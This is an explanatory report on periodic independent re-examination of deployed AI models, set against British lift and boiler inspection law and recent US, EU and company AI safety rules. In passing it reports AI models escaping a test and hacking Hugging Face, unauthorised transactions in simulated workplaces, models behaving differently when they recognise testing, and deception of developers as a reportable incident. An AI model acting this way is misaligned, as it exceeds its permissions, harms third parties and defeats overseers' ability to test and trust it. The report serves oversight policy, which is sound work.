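# Periodic re-examination of deployed AI models by independent competent persons

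## Thorough examination of equipment, and what a deployed AI model is

British law requires those who own or use lifts, cranes, pressure vessels and some other dangerous equipment to have a competent person check it for defects periodically, for as long as it stays in use, and report on them in writing. This is usually called a thorough examination. The competent person must know the equipment well enough to recognise a defect and judge how much it matters, and must be independent enough to report it impartially. An AI model also stays in public use for months or years after its developer first tests it. In that time the developer updates it, customers connect it to new things, and users learn to get more out of it. Periodic re-examination would apply the same idea to AI models. An independent competent person would systematically check a model at intervals while it is in use, and write a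 report each time.

### One lift over a year

People ride the passenger lift in an office block every working day, and if the doors start to stick, somebody tells the building manager. A maintenance contractor visits every few weeks to replace worn parts, top up fluids and make routine adjustments. Between visits, a trained member of the building's staff may check that the alarm works and that nobody can open the doors from the landing.

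Twice a year, a different person examines the lift. The owner typically appoints an inspection body to do this, according to LEIA's *SAFed Guidelines on the supplementary tests of in-service lifts* (2021), a note to lift owners from the industry's trade association. *Thorough examination and testing of lifts* (2008), a leaflet by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists the parts to be examined. They are the ropes, gearing, brakes, door interlocks, overload detector, electrical devices, governor (which senses when the car is moving too fast) and safety gear (which then grips the rails and stops it). Afterwards the examiner sends the owner a signed report that identifies the lift, describes any defect that is or could become a danger to people, and gives the date of the next examination.

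Suppose that in October, two months after the last examination, the contractor finds a damaged rope and fits new ones. The lift needs another thorough examination before anyone rides in it. HSE's question-and-answer page *Machinery* explains that regular servicing does not replace the examination, and that fitting new safety-critical parts brings it forward.

The duty sits in regulation 9 of the *Lifting Operations and Lifting Equipment Regulations 1998*, LOLER for short. It sets four occasions for an examination:

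- Before the employer first puts the equipment into service, unless the equipment is new and comes with a declaration of conformity no more than twelve months old.
- After installation, where safety depends on how the installers did their work. A tower crane therefore gets an examination each time a crew puts it up on a new site.
- At intervals in service, where the conditions of use cause deterioration that could become dangerous. The default is six months for anything that lifts people and twelve for most other equipment. A competent person can set different intervals in an examination scheme, a document that also fixes the parts to examine and the methods.
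- After exceptional circumstances that could have made the equipment unsafe. HSE's *Thorough examinations and inspections of lifting equipment* gives damage, failure, long disuse and major modification as examples.

An employer may not use another business's equipment, such as a crane, unless it comes with physical evidence of its last required examination. The hire firm usually arranges the examination, but the user remains legally responsible.

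Whether the periodic duty applies depends on the risk to people and has little to do with how sophisticated the machine is. On HSE's reading, a lifting robot that works alone in a fully fenced cell probably needs no thorough examination, because its failure could not endanger anyone. A similar robot does need one if it operates where workers have to replace the pallets.

In late 2025 HSE asked manufacturers, owners and users whether LOLER still suited modern equipment, aiming to remove burdens on business. The results, published in September 2026 in *Lifting Operations and Lifting Equipment Regulation (LOLER) Call for Evidence (CfE)*, did not contain enough evidence that reform would reduce burdens without undermining safety, and HSE left the law unchanged.

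### Four kinds of check

Several people check the lift over its life, and it is easy to confuse one kind of check with another. The right-hand column gives the closest equivalent an AI company might do, though some of the matches are loose.

| Check | Who does it | When | What it is for | Closest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design approval | Manufacturer or installer, who declares conformity | Once, before first use | Showing that the new lift meets the design rules | Developer's tests before release |
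| Maintenance | Contractor or own staff | Throughout use | Keeping the lift in working order | Fixes to the model, its instructions and its filters |
| In-service inspection | Trained person, often in-house | Between examinations | Catching faults early through simple checks | Company's own monitoring |
| Thorough examination | Competent person who does not maintain the lift | At intervals, and after damage or major change | Finding any defect that is or may become dangerous | Independent re-examination of the model in use |

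Thorough examination overlaps with maintenance, and HSE accepts that it can also serve as a check on the quality of the maintenance. That is also the reason for keeping the two apart, since a mechanic who examines a brake he set himself is assessing his own work.

In the AI field, an audit checks whether a company complies with a law or its own policy. An auditor can do that entirely from documents and interviews, without testing a model. A company could therefore pass an audit while its model has a serious fault, just as a lift owner could have every maintenance record in order for a lift with a cracked gear.

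### Boilers, insurers and the pressure rules

The case for re-examining approved equipment goes back to steam boilers. Boilers rarely worked above 10 pounds per square inch in the eighteenth century, but from the early nineteenth century Richard Trevithick and other engineers ran them above 30. Many users did not understand the boilers they had bought, and it was not unusual for someone to put bricks on a safety valve to raise the pressure. One factory inspector knew of a twelve-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers with four storeys of workers overhead. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* gives 104 recorded explosions and 209 deaths for the 1840s, and 483 explosions and 710 deaths for the 1860s. Better recording and the spread of steam power explain part of that rise, but deaths also seem to have grown faster than horsepower.

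Some of these boilers were faulty from the start, but others had once been sound. In *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872), Marten collected 1,046 cases, including ships and locomotives, and sorted them by supposed cause. He attributed 145 to worn-out, corroded or deteriorated boilers, 137 to excess pressure from wedged or overweighted safety valves and other carelessness, and 125 to faulty construction or neglected repairs. Most of the rest came from collapsed tubes, low water or causes he could not establish. Marten was chief engineer of a boiler inspection and insurance company, so he had a commercial interest in inspection. He also thought that gradual weakening caused far more explosions than rising pressure did, but his own tally of 145 against 137 gives little support for this. Still, corrosion and wedged valves arise after a boiler leaves the works, so approving its design could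 not have caught them.

For most of the century the only official response to a boiler explosion was a coroner's inquest, and then only if somebody had died. The jury seldom understood boilers and almost always returned a verdict of accidental death. The engineer Sir William Fairbairn wanted boilers inspected before they exploded. He canvassed manufacturers in Manchester in 1854, and an association of 271 steam users was formally established on 23 January 1855. It was later called the Manchester Steam Users' Association. Science Museum Group's *Manchester Steam Users Association* describes it as probably Britain's first boiler inspection authority. Members paid £2 to join and thirty shillings a year for each boiler. Its inspectors examined the boilers regularly and wrote a report each time, with one copy for the member and one for the file. Fairbairn said openly that he also wanted to remove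 "any pretence for Government inspection".

The association paid nothing if a boiler it had inspected burst, so some steam users stayed away. In 1859 a rival company in Manchester, the first formed to insure against boiler explosions, began to sell insurance together with inspection, according to *Boiler Insurance and Steam Power Co* in Grace's Guide. The association objected that insurance would make owners careless. It lost so much business that in 1864 it accepted financial liability for the boilers it inspected, in effect insuring them.

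Bartrip finds the private inspectors competent but their coverage poor. By one insurer's estimate, they covered fewer than 20,000 boilers in 1870, less than a fifth of the total even by the most generous count, and witnesses suspected that the owners who paid for inspection were the careful ones anyway. Clients disliked stopping production, so the inspector sometimes saw only the outside of the boiler. If he found it dangerous, he could not condemn it. The company could refuse to renew the policy, but some owners then ran the boiler uninsured, occasionally with disastrous results. A parliamentary committee considered compulsory inspection in 1870 and 1871 and rejected it, partly for fear that owners would stop feeling responsible. The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 provided for official inquiries after explosions but left inspection voluntary. Compulsory examination came later, and LOLER took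 over examination duties from the Factories Act 1961 and several other sets of rules.

Boilers now come under the *Pressure Systems Safety Regulations 2000*, the second British regime that offers a model for AI. Unlike LOLER, these regulations set no default interval between examinations, and they forbid anyone to operate a pressure system without a written scheme of examination. A competent person must draw up the scheme or certify it as suitable, and it must specify what to examine, how, and how often. It must cover every protective device, such as a safety valve, and every vessel, pipeline and length of pipework in which a defect could be dangerous. The user must also establish safe operating limits before switching the system on, and designers must build the system so that an examiner can carry out all the examinations it needs.

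The regulations define an examination as a careful and critical scrutiny that assesses the system's actual condition today and whether it will stay free of danger until the next examination "when properly used if normal maintenance is carried out". The examiner's forecast therefore assumes that other people will use and maintain the system properly. That assumption is mostly reasonable for a boiler, but it seems much less reasonable for a product that many strangers use at once, some of whom are trying to make it misbehave.

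### What a deployed AI system consists of

The AI models covered here are mainly language models and related models. The core of each model is a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, then adjusts them further until it follows instructions and declines certain requests. After that, the weights normally stay fixed until somebody trains the model again. When a user types a question, computers combine the text with the weights to produce an answer piece by piece, usually with an element of chance, so the same question can get different answers.

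People rarely use a model's weights on their own. For example, a bank might put an assistant on its website, using a model it rents from a developer. The bank writes instructions that the model receives before every conversation. It connects tools, perhaps one that looks up balances and another that files complaints. Filters screen what customers send and what the model returns, and access rules determine who can use the assistant and how much. If the bank wants the model to carry out a whole task, such as gathering the papers for a loan application, it adds a scaffold, which is software around the model that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps. The deployed system is the model and all of these components together. Its safeguards are the parts that exist to prevent harm (refusal training, filters, monitoring and access limits).

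The same weights can therefore be part of a harmless system or a dangerous one, just as the same robot can work inside a fence or beside a worker. For the same reason, two companies may share the role of dutyholder, which in British law is the party legally responsible for the equipment's safety. The developer controls the weights, the bank controls the instructions and the tools, and either can introduce a defect.

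An examiner's report on a lift identifies it by serial number. The AI equivalent of that individual lift is a version, meaning one fixed, identifiable state of the deployed system. If the bank rewrites a paragraph of the assistant's instructions or loosens a filter, it has a new version, even though the weights are the same. A company can change the system and keep the product name, so a report on "the bank's assistant" doesn't identify what was examined unless it also gives the version.

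Evaluating a model means giving it tasks and scoring what it does. An evaluator might send the bank's assistant two hundred differently worded requests for help in defrauding a customer and count how often it helps. Because the answers depend partly on chance, the useful result is a rate over many attempts. A lift examiner, by contrast, relies a good deal on looking and measuring. HSE notes that most lifting equipment needs no routine testing at its examinations, and that some overload tests can damage it. A lift examiner can see wear on a rope, but nobody can yet determine most of a model's behaviour by inspecting its weights, so an AI examiner has to rely on tests.

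Test results also depend on how much effort the tester puts into elicitation, which means bringing out what a model can do through better prompts, tools, more computing time for each answer, or further training. A model may fail a hard programming question when it has one attempt and no tools, but succeed when it can run its code and try ten times. A failed task may therefore mean that the model cannot do it or that the tester did not elicit the ability. Unlike a hoist, a model may also recognise that somebody is testing it (evaluation awareness) and behave differently as a result.

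### What can go out of date

LOLER requires periodic examination of equipment whose conditions of use cause it to deteriorate. Steel wears, ropes fray and boiler plates corrode, but a model's weights do not deteriorate. A copy stored today will hold the same numbers in twenty years, so on a literal reading of regulation 9, a model that nobody changes would never need a second examination. Periodic re-examination therefore makes sense only if something else in the examination can go out of date.

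A deployed AI system can change after it has been examined. The developer may retrain the model, a bank using it may add a tool that can move money, or an engineer may relax a filter that annoyed customers, so the version in use is no longer the one described in the report. The system's surroundings can also change. The bank's assistant may stay exactly the same while fraudsters discover it, or while customers begin to ask it for investment advice, a use nobody tested. Changes in a system's behaviour or in its fit with its surroundings are usually called drift, and they often happen without any announced new version.

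The remaining candidate is what examiners know how to find. Boiler engineers had this problem too. In 1866 a Leicester jury blamed an explosion on steam decomposing into explosive gases. Marten thought the manhole had weakened the shell, and an inspector who shared the jury's theory would have looked in the wrong place. The pressure regulations allow for changes in what examiners know by requiring the examiner to state in each report whether the scheme of examination is still suitable. Knowledge of how to examine AI models can change quickly. A new prompting method or a better scaffold can show that a model that passed its last examination could already do something the examiners had concluded it could not.

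## Recurring checks that AI laws and company policies already require

Illinois was the first American state to require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026, and the annual audits start in 2028. They check compliance with the Act, so the auditor need not test any of the developer's models. The European Union's rules and the developers' own policies come closer to re-examining the models, though both leave most of the testing to the developer.

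### The Illinois audit

The Act applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The audit duty applies only to large frontier developers, which are companies that train such models and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A company that first qualifies after the start date has 90 days before the duty begins. A bank that only rents a frontier model and connects it to its customers' accounts has no duties under the Act. Under LOLER, by contrast, a business that hires a crane is still responsible for having it examined.

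The auditor checks compliance with a single section of the Act. In that section, a large frontier developer must:

- Write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses third parties to assess both, and how it responds to incidents.
- Review the framework at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification.
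- Publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report summarises the developer's risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part.
- Send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.
- Make no materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about its compliance with the framework.

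The framework has to address catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must result from a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The framework does not have to address a defect that lets fraudsters use an assistant to empty pensioners' accounts one at a time.

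The duty concerning third parties is also weaker than it looks, because the framework only has to describe the developer's approach to using them. A sentence saying that the developer consults outside experts when it sees fit might be enough. The Act requires an audit "of compliance with the requirements of this Section", although *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, introduces the new checks as safety audits "of frontier AI models". None of the Section's requirements obliges anyone to retest a model after release unless the developer has substantially modified it, and the developer's own framework explains what counts as substantial.

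Suppose a developer tests a model carefully, releases it in February 2028 and then leaves it alone. In June somebody publishes a prompting method that gets the model to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. In November the auditor finds that the developer published its framework, followed it and reported the February tests accurately. Unless the framework promised further tests, the auditor can certify full compliance even though the model is now publicly known to be dangerous.

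The Illinois Act requires a developer to comply with its own framework. If a developer promises in its framework to retest every six months, the auditor has to check that it does, and the state can punish it if it doesn't. Illinois therefore enforces only the re-examination that a developer chooses to promise.

The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not mention access to the models. An auditor could argue for access on the grounds that rerunning a test is the only way to verify a reported result, but a developer might well resist, because "materials" does not naturally describe a running model.

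At the end the auditor writes a signed report, which must cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviation and recommendations for improvement;
- the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior people in charge and given them real power;
- the people who carried out the audit, any conflicts of interest they have, and how the auditing firm manages such conflicts;
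- the methods used and the information reviewed.

This document need not contain what a lift owner would expect in an examination report. It need not identify the version of any model, describe a model's condition, or include a judgement on whether the model will stay safe until the next examination. The British pressure regulations require an examiner to make that last judgement.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the state's attorney general. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must say what kind of material it removed and why. Officials who ask for access get the report subject to the same redactions. The developer must keep the full text for as long as the model is deployed and for five years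 afterwards.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, by suing for a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer violates the Act if, for example, it skips the audit, fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework. Every company covered has annual revenue above $500 million, so a $3 million penalty is less than 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue. The Act also does not stop a developer from keeping a model in use after a bad report.

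Federal law could eventually displace some of this. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws regulating AI developers. The Act lets a developer comply by following federal rules that Illinois has designated as equivalent, provided those rules also require independent audits. Oddly, as the Act is worded, the federally required audits must cover both the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and its incident reporting, while the Illinois audit does not cover the separate section on reporting incidents.

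### Which models the threshold catches

The number of operations used in training is a convenient legal test because a developer can estimate it before knowing what the model can do. Illinois counts the original training run and any later training by the developer. A model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train falls outside the Act, but if its developer uses another 2 × 10²⁵ on further training, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model becomes a frontier model, perhaps long after its release.

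Many of the most capable models may never reach that figure. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less, including some that had advanced the frontier of what AI can do. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, quotes Anthropic's statement that in many cases the models used "considerably less". It adds that the company has confirmed that its figures include the training done after the first run, so they are counted in much the same way as the Illinois figure.

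In a reply to the forum post, an outsider guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, are exceptions that used more than 10²⁶ operations. If that is right, Anthropic needs a framework and a yearly audit, but the framework has to cover only the models above that threshold. The Act would not require transparency reports for the rest, however capable or widely used they were. Illinois would not require an audit from a developer whose models all stayed below the threshold.

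Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, draws the same conclusion about a cutoff at 10²⁶ in 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. If developers keep finding ways to match existing capabilities with less computing power, a fixed threshold will miss more and more capable models, though larger training runs would have the opposite effect. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than most of its competitors, so he expects the lower threshold to affect it more than them, which he considers reasonable.

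The test is also hard to apply in practice. As McCandlish acknowledges, developers usually keep their training figures secret for competitive reasons, so often only the developer knows whether a model is covered. From January 2027 large frontier developers must file a yearly disclosure statement in Illinois. The Act lists its contents as names, addresses, owners and contacts, though the agency can ask for more. From 2029 the agency can also recommend changes to the law in an annual report, but only the legislature can move the threshold.

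### California and New York

Illinois took much of its Act from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025. SB 53 has the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and requires similar frameworks and transparency reports, but, as Morrison Foerster points out, it requires no audit. The developer assesses its own models and publishes a new report when it deploys a new or substantially modified one, but nobody has to re-examine a model that stays the same. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual third-party audits, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

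OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. SB 53 did not cover the hack, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. McCandlish blames the law's reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold. Even with a lower threshold, the definition of a reportable incident might have excluded the hack. The Illinois version, which closely follows California's, counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures somebody. The other reportable incidents are harm on a catastrophic scale, interference with a model's weights that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to elicit deception, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company could easily fall outside all of these categories. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026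 it asked California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar. According to a comparison by Levi and colleagues, it uses the same thresholds for training operations and revenue, but covers a model only if the computing also cost more than $100 million. Its threshold for a catastrophic risk is 100 people, compared with 50 in California and Illinois. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, as in Illinois, while California allows 15 days. The act doesn't require audits either, but it creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, so New York will have officials whose regular job is to read the companies' submissions.

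In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two bills on the same day. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes them as a framework for organisations that assess AI systems and a registry for auditors.

The first of them, SB 813, directs the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by January 2028 how it will designate "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and in choosing the measures and methods for doing so. According to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency is to judge candidates by their ability to do this for "an AI system or model in operation". Illinois's auditor reviews what a developer did, so SB 813 is closer to having a competent person examine the system itself.

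SB 813 expressly does not require an audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating a system in California. Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. If a model harms somebody and the victim sues, an audit that followed an identified standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

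The bill was originally much closer to equipment inspection. An early draft, listed in the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let private bodies certify AI models and withdraw certification from those that fell short. In a lawsuit over personal injury or property damage, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim showed otherwise. This presumption would have given developers a reason to seek and keep certification. It would also have made it harder for victims of a wrongly certified model to prove their case. The legislature dropped the certificates and the presumption.

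The second bill, AB 1405, regulates AI auditors but does not require anyone to use them. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), it requires a public registry of auditors by January 2029, after which unregistered people may not sell or conduct the audits it covers. A registered auditor must give the client a report with a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law. The state can investigate auditors, remove them from the registry and refer them to the attorney general. SB 813 defines a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed for compliance with state law. If the registry follows that definition, someone who only tests models and reports how the models behave may not need to register.

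### The European Union

European rules come closest to setting an interval for re-examining models. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The model's provider, usually its developer, must evaluate it, including by attacking it as an adversary would, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act leaves the details to a *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets the same legal duties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, and Meta refused.

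Before release, a company that has signed the code sends the European Commission's AI Office a model report explaining how it assessed the risks and why it considers them acceptable. It must update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification no longer holds. The code's examples include further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer, a material change in how people use the model, and serious incidents or near misses. Another example is a material improvement in evaluation methods, so even an unchanged model may need a new assessment. If the company itself makes the change, it must finish the assessment before users get the new version.

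For a company's most capable models on the market, the code adds a timetable. The AI Office must receive an updated report at least every six months, the same interval that LOLER sets for equipment that lifts people. The code allows exceptions, however:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed since the last report.
- The company will release a more capable model within a month.
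- The model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that the company has already assessed.

The first exception removes most of the interval's resemblance to LOLER's. A lift must be examined after six months even if its owner believes nothing has happened to it, because the examination is meant to check whether that is true. Under the code, the company decides whether its model has changed before anyone outside has examined it.

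For each systemic risk, the code requires qualified independent evaluators to test the model in addition to the company's own staff, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the company has searched early and found nobody suitable. If it found nobody, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty in its assessment. Signatories also agree to give some independent evaluators free access to models already on the market, including versions with fewer safeguards, to look for risks that emerge in use. The code sets no particular schedule for these evaluators, and their findings do not decide whether the model may stay on the market.

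Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers let it intervene when something looks wrong, but do not require it to carry out regular checks.

A different part of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, requires something like a recurring independent check. Systems are classed as high-risk by their purpose, such as recognising people by their faces or controlling a safety component. Most providers assess their own systems, but some need a certificate from an outside inspection body. The certificate lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and the body must reassess the system before extending the certificate. While the certificate is valid, the body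 periodically audits the provider's quality management and may run additional tests on the system. These rules do not cover a general-purpose chatbot merely because it is powerful.

### What the developers have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a safety policy before any of these laws applied to them. The early versions were specific about retesting and tied it to "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted so that a better algorithm counts as more computing power.

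In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch gains from further training and better tools. The second version, in October 2024, lengthened the three-month interval to six months. Anthropic argued that fewer, more thorough assessments were better than frequent small ones. The third version, in February 2026, set a timetable for reports instead of tests. Anthropic now promises to publish a risk report every three to six months, setting out what its models can do, how they might cause harm and how well its safeguards work. Outside experts must review the report in certain circumstances. The report is broader than a set of capability tests because it must include a judgement of the overall risk, but Anthropic can publish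 a new one without anyone repeating the tests on an older model.

In the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, published in December 2023, OpenAI promised to evaluate models as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. Independent third parties would audit the results, by reproducing them or reviewing the methods, at intervals set by OpenAI's safety advisory group. The April 2025 version ties testing mainly to events, including the release of a new frontier model, an update with unexpectedly large gains, and a change in deployment that makes an earlier report no longer reasonably applicable, such as letting customers retrain the model. OpenAI promises to bring in third-party evaluators if it judges that a deployment warrants deeper testing and if suitable evaluators are available.

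Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* changed in the same way. In May 2024 the company aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in further training. By February 2025 it had dropped those figures and instead intended to evaluate its most powerful models regularly, and more often if rapid progress made its safety margin look inadequate.

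There are good reasons for these changes. A fourfold increase in effective compute is hard to measure, a fixed schedule can lead to unnecessary tests, and an event such as letting customers retrain a model is a good reason to test whatever the date. But the companies have given up the part of their promises that an outsider could most easily check, which was whether three months had passed since the last evaluation. Only the company can tell whether an old report is still "reasonably applicable".

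The new state laws may strengthen this tendency. California can already penalize a large developer for breaking its own framework, and Illinois can do so from 2028. A company therefore risks a fine each time it is late if its policy says "every three months", but risks very little if the policy says "regularly". Neither state sets a minimum interval that would remove the advantage of the vaguer wording.

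Outside access may also grow through voluntary arrangements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This could keep people with the right knowledge close to the models throughout the year, but no law in Illinois, California or New York requires Anthropic's competitors to do the same.

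### The provisions set against LOLER

LOLER specifies what equipment must be examined, how often and by whom, and what follows from the findings. Each of the AI provisions specifies some of these.

| Provision | Who has the duty | What gets checked | How often | Who checks | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLER | Employer using the equipment | Condition of the equipment itself | Six or twelve months by default, and after damage or major change | Independent competent person | Employer may not use it until a dangerous defect is put right |
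| Illinois Act | Large frontier developer | Compliance with the Act and the developer's own framework | Yearly from 2028 | Independent auditor | Published report; penalties up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | Developer's assessment of its models | At release or substantial modification | Developer | State can seek penalties for breaches |
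| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody has to commission a check | Risks of a system, or compliance with state law | No set interval | Designated organisation or registered auditor | Audit can serve as evidence in court; a bad auditor can lose its status |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Model and its safeguards | At release, after material change, and every six months for top models, with exceptions | Provider, usually with outside evaluators | Commission can fine the provider or restrict the model |
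| Company policies | Developer, by its own choice | Model capabilities, safeguards and overall risk | After set events; Anthropic also reports every three to six months | Mainly the developer | Company decides, though some states can penalise a broken promise |

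## Writing the examination scheme: what is tested and what counts as a pass

AI laws and company policies mostly leave the developer to choose the tests. The owner of a boiler has less freedom, because the examiner works from a written scheme that a competent person has drawn up or approved. HSE's *Written schemes of examination*, a leaflet on pressure systems, lists what a scheme typically contains:

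- the items in the system, and which parts of them to examine;
- the nature of each examination, including any tests of protective devices;
- the preparatory work that makes the item safe to examine;
- any examination needed before first use;
- the maximum interval between examinations;
- the critical parts that a competent person must examine after a repair or modification, before the system goes back into use;
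- the name of the competent person who certified the scheme, and the date.

*The Pressure Systems Safety Regulations 2000* require a competent person to review the scheme from time to time, in case the conditions of use have changed. For lifting equipment, HSE also expects the scheme to describe any other inspections, and the owner to protect it from unauthorised changes. The person who writes the scheme need not carry out the examination.

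An AI examination scheme should cover every safeguard, just as a boiler's scheme covers every protective device. To prepare, the examiner may need a copy of the system with the filters switched off, some test accounts, and invented customer records so that a mistaken transfer moves no money. The original can keep running while the examiner works on the copy, whereas a boiler has to stop.

An AI scheme has to set a pass mark for each test before testing begins. Otherwise the examiner will be under pressure to choose one that the results meet. A scheme for lifting equipment can omit pass marks because the industry already has standard procedures and criteria for most common equipment, and the examiner knows from these how much wear is too much. But nobody has settled how often a bank's assistant can help fraudsters and still pass.

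### A scheme for the bank's assistant

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for the US Department of Defense, would require the developer to produce evidence for the claim that, within its defined scope, the system will do its job without unacceptable risks. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, similarly asks outside evaluators to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims.

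For the bank's assistant, the claim might cover answering questions about accounts, filing complaints and preparing loan applications. The scheme could then look like this:

| Part | What to record | What to test | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Digital fingerprint of the file | What the model can do with safeguards off and strong elicitation | Below the danger threshold with a margin, or safeguards strong enough for the capability found |
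| System instructions | Full text | Conduct on ordinary and awkward tasks, with these exact instructions | Unauthorised actions in fewer than 1% of trials |
| Tools and scaffold | Each tool, its permissions and its spending limit | Loan and complaint tasks that offer chances to overstep | No transfer without the customer's approval in 3,000 trials |
| Safeguards | Version and settings of every filter and monitor | Each safeguard alone, then all together, under attack | Attackers with a stated budget succeed less often than a stated limit |
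| Access tiers | Who gets which tools, limits and filters | The same tests in every tier, and attempts to enter a tier without permission | Every tier passes |

The numbers are only illustrations. Testing can show whether wrongful transfers are rarer than one in a thousand, but someone has to decide whether that rate is tolerable. The scheme must also state the maximum interval between examinations, which may differ from part to part.

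System instructions can be a safety-critical part of a deployed model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on a model it released in September, describes tests in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 38.0 per cent, which fell to 7.4 per cent when OpenAI added to its instructions a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. An engineer who later cut that policy to shorten the instructions could undo most of the improvement without changing the weights. Astra depended on the policy less, with rates of 6.8 per cent without it and 4.3 per cent with it.

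Access tiers need separate tests because the same model can behave differently for different users. OpenAI applies stricter limits to users it believes are under 18, and it has trained Astra to refuse more when the company flags a user as potentially high risk. An examiner who used only an ordinary adult account would not see either of these behaviors.

### Fixing the version

Even in a developer's own reports, one model name can refer to several versions. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models, and so may differ from the figures it published at launch. Two reports on "GPT-5.6 Sol" could therefore describe different systems.

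The usual way to fix a version is to record its hash, a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. Changing one number in the weights changes the hash. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) shows how a public agency that scores grant applications with AI could do this. The agency would sign a list of hashes for the model, the prompt template, the scoring criteria and the software that runs them. It would put the list in a public log before using the system, so it could not quietly redefine the approved configuration afterwards. For the bank's assistant, the list should also cover the filters, tools and access rules.

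The examiner must then confirm that customers get the listed version. Some chips have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that can measure what software it has loaded and sign the result. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the tests inside such an area and later giving users proof that their answers come from the tested model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the technology as very close to ready but one to four years away, and leaves open whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough.

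With less effort, examiners can send the same prompts to the examined version and to the public service, then compare the answers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a finding by Gao and colleagues that a third of the audited services offering Meta's freely downloadable Llama models deviated from the reference weights. But a mismatch does not prove fraud. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers choose their own settings and default instructions, usually without documenting them. *CertClaim* (2026) describes the same difficulty with coding agents, where a new system prompt can make the right model look like the wrong one.

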